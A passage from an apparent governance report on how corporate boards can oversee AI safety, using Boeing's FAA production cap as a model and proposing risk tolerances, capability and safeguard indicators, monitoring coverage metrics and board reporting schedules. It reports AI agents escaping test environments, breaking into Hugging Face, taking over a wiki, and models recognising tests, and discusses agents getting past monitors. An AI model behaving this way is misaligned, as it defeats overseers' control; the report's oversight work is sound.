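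The FAA tied these measures to a decision Boeing wanted, which was permission to raise 737 Max production above the cap. FAA head Mike Whitaker said in *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement* that the agency would approve no increase until it was satisfied. Senior FAA officials would review the measures with Boeing every week, and the agency would send more inspectors into the factories (FAA, 2024). In September, Whitaker told reporters that the measures had to be "in the green" before production could pass a certain level, according to *Boeing Must Be 'in the Green' Before 737 Max Cap Is Lifted* (Bloomberg Law, 2024).

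The condition had some effect. In July 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that one measure was still below its threshold and that Boeing would fix it before asking for a higher rate. Aerospace America (2025) noted that he did not say which one. The FAA also wanted Boeing to rehearse the problems that faster production might cause, according to AVweb's *FAA Weighs Boeing Production Cap Decision*. In October 2025 the FAA raised the cap to 42 a month, after its inspectors carried out what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines.

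The second increase went less smoothly. In May 2026 Ortberg said that all the measures were "very positive" and that production would reach 47 a month within a couple of months (Boeing, *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says*, 2026). Boeing had already tested its system at that rate, and an FAA spokesperson told the Seattle Times that the agency supported the increase (AviationPros, 2026). In September Ortberg said that Boeing could not make wings fast enough, and by late October he had moved the date to early 2027 (CNA, *Boeing will not reach 737 production target until early 2027*, 2026). In November Boeing was still building about 42 a month and planned to cut 5% of its commercial workforce, according to a press report republished by Head Topics (*Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*).

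The measures were meant to show whether Boeing was building planes properly, not whether it could build more of them, so the delay doesn't mean they failed. Holding production at 42 until the wings catch up is what a careful manufacturer would do. But the delay suggests that good readings at one production rate, even with a trial at the next, are a poor guide to what will happen when the higher rate has to last for months.

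It is harder to say whether the planes are safer. Boeing's vice president for quality says a new rule about when a plane may move down the line halved out-of-sequence work, but that is the company's own figure, and the extra inspectors may explain some of the drop. The figures also depend on who looks for defects, because a plant will report little rework if workers pass their own mistakes. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (September 2024) found that workers in some parts of Boeing's operations could inspect the quality of their own work.

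Still, a board could learn more from the six measures than from the many reports Boeing's directors received before 2024. The measures fit on one page, and bad readings delayed something managers wanted.

### The scapegoat objection

Naming one responsible person can make it easy to blame that person after an accident and change nothing else. Boeing's history supports this concern. Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX crashes, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot whom they accused of deceiving the FAA about the software. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing also dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and the door plug blew off four years later under his successor.

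Part 5 would not have allowed Boeing to name Forkner as its accountable executive, because he had no control over the company's budget or staffing. Requiring the accountable executive to have the money and authority makes it harder to put the blame on someone junior. A company can still replace that executive and change nothing else, which is closer to what happened with Muilenburg. Part 5 tries to address this by making every manager accountable for safety in their own area and by requiring the company to correct the weaknesses it finds, whoever is in charge.

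An executive who expects blame may also prefer not to hear bad news. The confidential reporting system and the duty to keep records make it harder for the executive to stay uninformed, though they cannot ensure that anyone reads a report carefully. On balance, the objection is strong against naming a safety manager who has no budget and much weaker against naming the person who sets the budget. That person may still have little more than a title, so directors should ask what money or staff the executive has moved because of a safety review. Manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know how well the rule will work for them.

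AI companies have no exact equivalent of aviation's accountable executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not control the resources that the safety policy needs, and so looks more like the safety managers who report to an accountable executive. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the aviation role, although OpenAI's framework lacks Part 5's explicit rule that the person who delegates work remains responsible for it. xAI's plan for several "risk owners" could leave nobody accountable for a danger that falls between two owners' areas. A board could fix much of this with a short resolution that makes the chief executive accountable for the safety of training and deployment, whoever does the work, and sets dates for reviewing the figures.

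## Choosing risk indicators for AI development

An accountable executive needs to review figures that bear on the harm the board worries about. Refineries can count leaks, but AI companies mostly have test scores, and directors can't tell from these how likely a catastrophe is or how good the safeguards need to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) contains the most complete proposal for connecting test scores to risk and safeguards.

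### From a tolerance to a stopping rule

Campos and colleagues begin with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. It serves the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite. They would like companies to state it as the probability and severity of a harm, such as less than a 1% chance a year of an attack that causes $500 million of damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe an event and give a number only for its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

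The company then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, with a probability for each step. It uses the risk model to set thresholds for a key risk indicator (KRI), usually the score on a capability evaluation, and a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well a safeguard works. If the KRI reaches its threshold and the KCI has not met its own, development stops until the KCI does. Campos and colleagues want development to stop, not just release, because they think a model could cause harm while it is still in training.

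Once a company has set any two of its risk tolerance, key risk indicator (KRI) threshold and key control indicator (KCI) threshold, the risk model determines the third. Developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so Campos and colleagues expect companies to adjust mainly the capabilities of their models. A company that cannot improve its safeguards would have to limit its models' capabilities to stay within its tolerance.

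KCIs can cover three kinds of safeguard. Containment keeps thieves from stealing the model and the model from escaping its computers. Deployment measures stop users from misusing it. Assurance processes would provide positive evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so, but in early 2025 none offered strong guarantees for large language models.

A tolerance in this form could give AI companies the common unit they lack, because the chances of two rare harms can be added together, at least approximately. Campos and colleagues therefore treat the tolerance as a budget that the company divides among its models' capabilities. A company that wants to sell coding tools might allocate more of the budget to cyber risk and less to everything else.

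They think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does when it requires catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They ask developers to set one themselves, in consultation with the public, until regulators act. A company that sets no explicit tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

Companies have done little of this in public. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against the method and found that none stated a tolerance combining probability with severity. Nor did any set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic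 losses, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI has one of the rare numerical thresholds for a key risk indicator, covering AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The threshold is clear, but it can be met only after the faster pace has lasted for months. A board would also want an earlier trigger, such as twice the 2024 pace.

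Campos and colleagues point out that a company can do most of this work before the final training run, including setting the tolerance, the risk model and both thresholds, which leaves mainly testing for when there is pressure to release. This also partly answers Anthropic's objection that its tests change too often for directors to approve them in advance, since directors could approve the tolerance and the method for setting thresholds and leave the choice of tests to the staff.

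### A worked pair

Suppose that the board of an invented AI company accepts no more than a 1% chance a year that its model enables a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The company uses a very simple risk model:

**yearly risk = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success**

Its experts expect 20 criminal groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack. The added chance of success is how much the model would improve a group's odds if the group could use it freely, and it rises with the model's score on a hacking test. For numbers this small, the expected number of successful attacks is almost the same as the chance of at least one. Dividing the 1% tolerance by both the number of groups and the added chance of success therefore gives the largest share of groups that the safeguards can let through.

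| Score on hacking test (KRI) | Added chance of success per group | Largest share that may get through | Share the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 percentage points | 100% | None |
| 40 | 0.2 percentage points | 25% | 75% |
| 60 | 1 percentage point | 5% | 95% |
| 80 | 5 percentage points | 1% | 99% |

At a score of 60, for example, 1% ÷ (20 × 1%) is 5%, so the safeguards have to stop at least 95% of the groups.

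The company's safeguards stop 97%, which is enough for a model that scores 60. If the next model scores 80, the yearly risk is 20 × 3% × 5%, or 3%, three times the tolerance. Managers then have to raise the safeguards to 99% or stop development. The board could raise the tolerance to 3%, but it would have to record that it had tripled the risk it accepts on other people's behalf.

The KCI should measure the share of attackers the company stops, whether by refusing their prompts or by closing their accounts. A model that refuses 99% of hostile prompts stops fewer than 99% of attackers, because an attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of working, 63% of attackers would succeed within 100 tries. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attackers would get through, the company needs about 300 test attackers, even if all of them fail.

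### Where the numbers come from

The least certain column in the table is the added chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate a number of this kind. In its scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The paper looks at one step, the chance that the group succeeds in making and deploying the malware.

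The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five exercises, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest exercise a model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25%. Each expert gave an estimate, discussed it with the others and then revised it.

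The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The first estimate is long out of date. The second implies that the model adds between 15 and 40 percentage points. In the hypothetical company's table, a range that wide would change the share that may get through by a factor of almost three.

The pilot was also very small. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread what they were estimating. Experts had 15 minutes for each exercise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version of the method that gives experts more time between rounds and collects a range with each best guess. But a risk model may have tens of parameters, and experts must estimate each at five levels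 of capability, so a model with 20 parameters requires 100 estimates from each expert.

Some researchers save effort by using language models in place of human experts to estimate risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, calls this circular because the tool making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. The paper doesn't rule out the practice, since human experts are scarce. Directors should at least know which estimates came from a language model.

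Jackson and colleagues are also cautious about benchmarks. A benchmark can show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much damage they would do. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Many now reach the top score on older benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks useless as KRIs for the next model because the score cannot rise further.

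Uplift trials give more direct evidence. Researchers give people with little experience a task, let some of them use the model, and compare the results. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers with the model succeed at a hacking exercise, against 5 of 50 without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small, the result is consistent with anything from a drop of 4 points to a rise of 24. Volunteers may also be less determined than criminals, and a better model can come out before the trial's results do. As AI spreads into ordinary software, researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group that works without it.

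Records of real attacks can supply baseline figures, such as how often criminals attempt an attack. They rarely help estimate the added risk from AI, because the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether attackers used AI.

Errors in a risk model's estimates multiply. If the model has three steps and each estimate is 1.5 times too low, the overall estimate is more than three times too low. Jackson and colleagues add that most risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

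Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought of, so their totals are closer to a minimum than a maximum. This is a serious problem for the stopping rule, because a company needs a maximum to support a claim that it is under its tolerance. Directors who hear that the risk is 0.8%, against a tolerance of 1%, should ask which scenarios managers left out. The models are more reliable for ranking safeguards, because two models with different estimates of the yearly damage may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

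### Indicators tied to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It covers the whole system, while a KRI and KCI pair covers one route to harm. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An airliner is safe because of thousands of decisions made throughout that process, and test flights are one step among many. They argue that AI safety cases too often amount to saying that testers looked for dangerous behavior and found none. They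 also warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made. The criticism is fair, though they acknowledge that existing proposals also include monitoring after release.

A company can check a safety case by attaching measurements to its claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires this and calls the measurements safety performance indicators. If an indicator passes its threshold, its claim is false, and the company has to correct the system or restrict its use, for example by lowering the cars' speed or taking them off the road. The term has a looser meaning in aviation, where a bad reading leads managers to investigate.

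An AI company might let AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, write much of its code. Its safety case might include the claim that monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy the model's weights. The indicator could be the share of staged attempts that the monitor catches, with a threshold of 98%. If the monitor catches only 93%, the claim fails, and managers no longer have a complete argument for using the agents internally. A director learns which approval is in doubt without seeing how the agents got past the monitor.

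A safety claim can be false in a way that its indicator does not measure, so a good reading does not prove the claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) therefore proposes "meta-SPIs", which check the indicators themselves. One records every accident that no lower-level indicator had warned of. Another records when an indicator fails again before staff have finished analyzing its last failure, which suggests that the analysts are overloaded. A third records problems that recur after the company said it had fixed them.

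Directors could use all three, since they need only dates and indicator names. But Ratiu and colleagues wrote about automated driving and described their work as an initial step that they still planned to validate. A large fleet of cars also produces far more data on ordinary failures than an AI company has on attempts to steal its model weights, so an AI company would depend more on staged tests.

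### Candidate leading indicators

The lower tiers of the refinery standard count challenges to safeguards and lapses in their upkeep, and an AI company could count much the same things. OpenAI has published some information of this kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. In August 2026, after pausing some training for two weeks, OpenAI said that it had expanded its monitoring coverage.

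These are one announcement and one account of a near miss, but a director would need the same figures every quarter. The table turns those figures into indicators and adds five proposed ones, most modeled on refinery practice.

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Owner | Likely failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored agent activity | Share of actions by AI agents inside the company that a monitor checks | Monitoring logs and computing records | Head of security | The total leaves out agents that nobody logged | Partly public |
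| Alert response | Share of alerts that staff resolve within a set time | Alert logs | Head of security | Staff dismiss alerts to beat the clock | Proposal |
| Near misses | Events in which a safeguard failed, or faced a real test, without serious harm | Incident reports | Risk officer | Staff stop reporting | Single cases public |
| Overdue safeguard repairs | Known weaknesses still open after their repair date | Repair tickets | Head of safeguards | Managers move the dates | Proposal |
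| Time to evaluation | Days from saving a new version of a model to finishing its capability evaluations | Training and test logs | Head of evaluations | Staff rush the tests | Proposal |
| Skipped or shortened evaluations | Share of planned tests that staff dropped or cut before a decision | Test plan and logs | Internal audit | Managers write a shorter plan | Proposal |
| Safety staffing | Share of approved safety posts filled, and models per evaluator | Personnel records | Chief executive | Managers relabel other staff | Proposal |

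**Monitored activity.** The company should count total agent actions using a record separate from the monitoring system, such as the one that shows which programs used its computers. If the monitoring system recorded 10 million agent actions in a month and checked 9.5 million of them, coverage would appear to be 95%. If computing records revealed another 2 million actions that the system missed, the true share would be 79%. Coverage doesn't measure how well the monitor detects problems, so the company should report it alongside the share of staged violations that the monitor catches.

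Managers can reduce the number of overdue repairs by extending deadlines, and the total can fall while one category gets worse, as happened at Texas City. The report should therefore show the age of the oldest serious weakness and how many deadlines managers extended. Anthropic's duty to disclose missed safety goals in its Risk Reports comes close to this indicator, but missing a goal for improving safeguards is different from having a known weakness in one.

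**Time to evaluation.** During training, a company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Campos and colleagues want these tested at fixed intervals of time and also whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. Delays use up the margin between a trigger and a limit. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the gap between tests grows from three months to five, the trigger has to move from 15 points below the limit to 25. The report should give both the average delay and the longest. If staff start using a checkpoint before its scheduled test, the delay should be counted from when they start using it.

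**Skipped evaluations.** The company should set the test plan before training and record any later change with a reason. Some changes will be sensible, such as dropping a test that turns out to be broken. Internal audit should be responsible for this figure, because the head of evaluations may have agreed to cut a test to meet a release date.

A rising count of near misses may mean that safeguards are getting worse or that staff are reporting more honestly, and a limit on the count would give managers a reason to discourage reports. It is better to limit how long an investigation may take, and to tell directors how many near misses were found by an automated monitor and how many were reported by employees.

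**Staffing** is the only one of the seven indicators that can change well before a safeguard does. If a company doubles the number of models it trains and hires no more evaluators, overdue and shortened tests will probably follow a few months later. Headcount is a poor measure of skill, but a director can compare it with the training budget in the same report. The chief executive should be responsible for this indicator because they control both headcount and the training budget.

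### The validation problem

No one has shown that any of these indicators predicts an AI catastrophe. An insurer can check its estimates of flood risk against decades of floods, but the events that AI risk models describe have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues say that near misses are not well documented either. They note that a risk model cannot be shown to be valid without comparing it with real outcomes, which the model is meant to prevent. A director could reasonably ask why a release should wait for an indicator that may not predict anything. An indicator can also do harm by giving false reassurance, as the injury rate did at BP.

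Nobody has established that these indicators predict harm, but that matters mainly when managers cite a good reading as proof that a model is safe to release. Directors need much less evidence to act on a bad reading. If a company justifies using its agents internally by saying that it monitors them, but it monitors only 79% of what they do, its argument has a gap whether or not coverage predicts catastrophes. The board can act on that gap because the company is not doing what it said it would do.

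Companies can also test parts of the system now. They can compare experts' estimates with the results of uplift trials, a comparison that Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. They can vary each estimate in the risk model to see which ones change the result, and focus on those. They can also write down every assumption and the evidence for it, so that when a new AI model or kind of attack appears, someone checks the assumptions it affects. These steps show directors where the total risk estimate is most likely to be wrong, though they don't prove that it is right.

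Leading indicators can be tested in a more ordinary way, against small failures, which are much more common than catastrophes. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing what the leading measures predicted with what the lagging ones later recorded. An AI company could check, for every near miss, whether an indicator for the failed safeguard had already passed its trigger. If that was true of 12 near misses out of 20, but the indicator was past its trigger 60% of the time anyway, it predicted nothing.

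Even a successful test would cover only frequent failures. Directors could learn something about catastrophes from it only if those failures can lead to one, as leaks can lead to refinery fires but workers' falls do not. An agent getting past its monitor is plausibly a step toward catastrophe, but a user tricking a chatbot into swearing probably isn't.

A single company may have too few near misses to learn much from. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a trusted third party to collect reports across the industry. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss, or their figures would be as hard to compare as BP's refinery inspection counts were.

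## Regular reports on training runs, evaluations and deployment decisions

Indicators help directors only if someone records the figures, checks them and sends them in time to inform decisions. Managers have three natural occasions to report on a model: before a training run starts, after a round of capability evaluations, and when someone proposes deploying it. A two-page quarterly report can then summarize the main points for the full board. AI companies already write much of this material for their own staff or for regulators, but none of the policies described so far requires them to send all of it to directors on a schedule. The forms and deadlines proposed here are untested.

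| | Training run | Capability evaluation | Deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | Ten working days before the start, with updates during the run | Within five working days of the last test, and before any decision that relies on it | Five working days before a release or wider internal use, and again 30 days after |
| Written by | Head of the training run | Head of evaluations | Executive who wants to deploy the model |
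| Reviewed by | Risk officer and head of security | Risk officer and outside testers | Risk officer and internal audit |
| Decision for directors | Whether the run may start before all its safeguards are ready | Whether to treat a threshold as reached when the evidence is unclear | Whether to stop the deployment or allow an exception |

The reports would go to the board committee that handles safety. Directors would decide only the matters in the last row, and managers would decide everything else. The risk officer reviews every report but writes none, because Campos and colleagues want the executive who runs the risk process to stay out of risk decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer lacks that separation because the role includes approving releases.

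The examples come from the invented company with the hacking test, whose board accepts a 1% chance a year of a major cyberattack. Its safeguards stop 97% of attackers, which makes its limit a score of 66. If they stopped 98% the limit would be 71, and if they stopped 95% it would be only 60. (These values assume that, between scores of 60 and 80, each extra point raises an attacker's chance of success by the same percentage.)

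### Before and during a training run

OpenAI has come closest to requiring a report before training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. By November, OpenAI was enforcing part of this with software. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that gives each research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job needs output from a model. Research jobs that use AI agents must have an approved safety case. If someone orders a job to stop, its access to model output ends within 35 seconds.

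Those documents could supply most of a board report, but OpenAI has not promised to send them to directors. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), staff decide at each stage whether protections are sufficient, and their decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. This wording does not require anyone to send the committee anything. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models already in use, so they can leave out a model still in training.

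The proposed report has six fields, filled in here for the invented company's next run.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace the company's coding model |
| Scale relative to the last run | Three times the computing power |
| Expected capabilities | Hacking score of 70, with a likely range of 64 to 76. The last forecast was 5 points too low |
| Safeguards before the start | No internet connection; monitor working. An upgrade to stop 98% of attackers is due on November 20, four weeks after the start |
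| Conditions for pausing | Score passes 66 before the upgrade works, or 71 after it; any contact with the internet; monitor off for an hour |
| Surprises | Staff add these during the run, with dates |

Companies can report a training run's computing power as a ratio to the previous run's, which lets directors see how big a step the company is taking without revealing the amount used. The size of the step matters because a run three times the size of the last one is more likely to produce abilities that nobody predicted.

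The forecast is possible because developers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the resources used in training and a model's performance. Campos and colleagues suggest using them to work out which thresholds a model will probably cross, so that staff can prepare the safeguards first. In the example, the upgrade would be enough for a model that scores 70, but the likely range goes up to 76, and a model at that level would need safeguards that stop about 98.6% of attackers. A director who compares the two fields can see that the company has planned for its central forecast but not for the top of its range. Because the last forecast was too low, the director has reason to ask about this before the run starts.

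Managers should write the pausing conditions before the run, because once a costly run is under way, everyone involved has a reason to explain away a bad result. The Deepwater Horizon crew needed an agreed pressure reading for the same reason. Some conditions can work automatically. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include an alert that calls a staff member and pauses the affected run, and "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognizes that it is in a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would have to write its own conditions for the rest of training and for deployment.

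The conditions also need to specify who can restart a run and what must have changed first. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its models got limited internet access in September 2026, and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. A specific change like this gives directors something to check, unlike a general statement that procedures have been reviewed.

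In the last field, the head of the run should report any ability or behavior that the forecast and safety case missed, even if it did not trigger a pause. Campos and colleagues want testers to attack the model without a fixed set of topics, to find dangers that nobody listed in advance. This field is the easiest to leave blank, so if there is nothing to report, the entry should state how many hours people spent looking.

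### Evaluation results and the effort behind them

Stelling and colleagues give one example of a regular schedule for evaluation results, G42's promise to produce detailed internal reports on its most advanced models at least every six months. The reports go to its executive committee and a "Frontier AI Governance Board", and Stelling and colleagues gave G42 half marks for reporting risk to senior management and the board. But the governance board consists of four managers, including the company's top lawyer, and G42 does not promise to send the results to its directors.

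The first two fields in an evaluation report are the result and the margin, which is the distance between the result and the limit. The invented company's current model scores 59 against a limit of 66, a margin of 7 points. The third field, which records how hard the testers tried, makes that margin less reassuring.

Suppose the model scored 51 when testers gave it one attempt at each task, 55 with ten attempts and 59 with 100, a gain of 4 points for each tenfold increase. If the pattern continues, the model would reach 66 with about 56 times as many attempts as the testers allowed, and a criminal with enough time and money for computing might well make that many. The same 7-point margin would be much stronger evidence if the score had stopped rising after ten attempts.

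OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Campos and colleagues ask testers to try as hard as a real attacker would, including by giving the model more computing power for each problem. The board report should therefore give the number of attempts, the staff hours, the tools supplied, whether testers used a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and how much the score rose the last time testers put in more effort.

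An evaluation should report one of three results: below the threshold, above it, or "cannot rule it out". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Boards should treat uncertain results this way by default, since otherwise a company that tests badly can report every one of them as a pass. OpenAI also warns that a high score on some of its quick tests does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold, although these tests can show that a model is below one. A high score should lead to slower and more expensive tests, in which people do the task or experts try to misuse the model.

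The fourth field is the view of outside testers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI suggests what embedded evaluators could tell a board. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential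 information from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

A board could learn more from the same testers by asking them to write their own paragraph in the evaluation report. Managers would be allowed to answer the paragraph but not edit it, and the testers should write it before the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives a Risk Report within a week of the board and is asked to comment within 30 days, so directors could wait about five weeks between reading the managers' version and seeing the reviewer's comments. Anthropic is considering having the review finished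 first. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits important information.

The fifth field should record dissent. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have reasons to report good news, so senior people may hear only a fraction of the bad news. The report should quote the strongest objection and then give the managers' answer. If nobody objected, the author should list who read the draft.

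### Deployment decisions, internal as well as public

A board that hears only about public releases will miss a lot of the risk, because employees often use a model before customers do and with fewer restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give models access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. An agent with that access could do damage that a customer's chatbot could not. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

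The deployment report records who approved the decision, the evidence for it, any exceptions, and what changed afterwards. It should name individuals rather than a group such as "the leadership team", and give the date of approval. It should also cite the evaluation report by date, so that anyone can see whether the company retrained the model after testing it.

OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record, for each model the framework covers, why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. A board could ask for those conditions in the deployment report and treat them as triggers. For example, if a company releases a coding model because its hacking score is below 66, that reason no longer holds once a customer uses better tools to get a score of 66 or higher.

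An exception is permission to go without a safeguard. Some are sensible. A company might let a few security firms use its model without the filter that blocks hacking questions, because their work requires asking such questions. Each exception should have an owner and an end date, and continuing it past that date should count as a breach. Otherwise exceptions accumulate, and within a few years nobody knows which safeguards still apply to whom.

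Anthropic and OpenAI already review some past decisions. Each Anthropic Risk Report must revisit certain internal deployments made since the previous report and judge whether they still look reasonable in light of what the company has learned. This review can come up to six months after the decision. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exemption is reasonable as long as the new model gets its own report, but customers may keep using the old model.

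Boards should also ask for a follow-up after 30 days. It can be a paragraph listing new ways around the safeguards, changes to the model, misuse by customers, and any safeguard that staff loosened because users complained. Loosening a safeguard can undo the basis for the approval without anyone making a formal decision.

### Between meetings

If a board meets every 13 weeks and managers finish its papers two weeks before each meeting, directors will discuss an event eight and a half weeks after it happens, on average. A company that releases a model every six weeks will usually release two between meetings. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so it could have started and finished without a board that meets quarterly knowing.

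It is better to keep the quarterly report and add short notices for particular events than to meet every week, which would turn directors into managers. A notice can be half a page covering what happened and when, what staff have done, what they do not know, and when the next update will come. The times in the table are proposals, all measured from the first evidence of the event.

| Event | Chief executive | Chair of the safety committee | Full board |
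|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its containment, someone steals model weights, or a model contributes to serious harm | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| An indicator passes its limit, or a run meets a condition for pausing | 4 hours | 24 hours | 3 days |
| The risk officer and chief executive disagree about going ahead | Not applicable | 24 hours | Before the decision takes effect |
| Managers allow an exception | Before it starts | 24 hours | Next quarterly report |
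| An indicator passes its trigger | 1 day | 1 week | Next quarterly report |

Staff should never wait for directors before stopping something dangerous. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By comparison, allowing an hour to reach the chief executive is generous.

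The four-hour limit for notifying the chair also has some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Under a four-hour rule, the chair would have known at least a day before the break-in. The replay was a favorable test, though, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident. A new kind of escape might take much longer to notice.

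Counting the notice deadline from the first evidence of an event stops managers from delaying while they debate what to call it. Reuters reported that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. That may have been a defensible reading of its rules at the time. A board notice should depend on a plainer fact, such as whether an agent used a system without permission.

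OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended, all released on September 16. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered the incidents on dates including May 25, July 9 and August 9, so the public learned of those 114, 69 and 38 days later. Directors may have heard sooner, but OpenAI has not said when it told them. It has now decided to publish such reports sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behavior, so it can also report to its board that early.

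A notice is less useful if directors cannot act on it until they meet. Delaware law allows committees of one director, so the board could authorize the safety committee's chair to hold a release or pause a run for up to 72 hours while the other directors arrange a call. The power should then lapse, because one part-time director should not be able to stop the company's main business indefinitely.

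### A quarterly report on two pages

The fictional company's board meets on October 14 to review the quarter from July to September. Page one of its report lists ten indicators. A higher reading is worse for the hacking score, the delays and the skipped tests, while a lower reading is worse for the others.

| Indicator | Limit | Trigger | Last three quarters | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking score of the strongest model | 66 | 58 | 44, 52, 59 | **Past trigger.** The next model will probably pass 66 |
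| Test attackers stopped | 95% | 96% | 98%, 97%, 97% | 485 of 500. The next model needs at least 98% |
| Agent actions monitored | 95% | 97% | 98%, 98%, 92% | **Past limit.** See page two |
| Staged violations caught by the monitor | 95% | 97% | 98%, 98%, 98% | Same tests as last quarter |
| Urgent alerts reviewed within 15 minutes | 90% | 95% | 97%, 96%, 94% | **Past trigger.** Night team is two people short |
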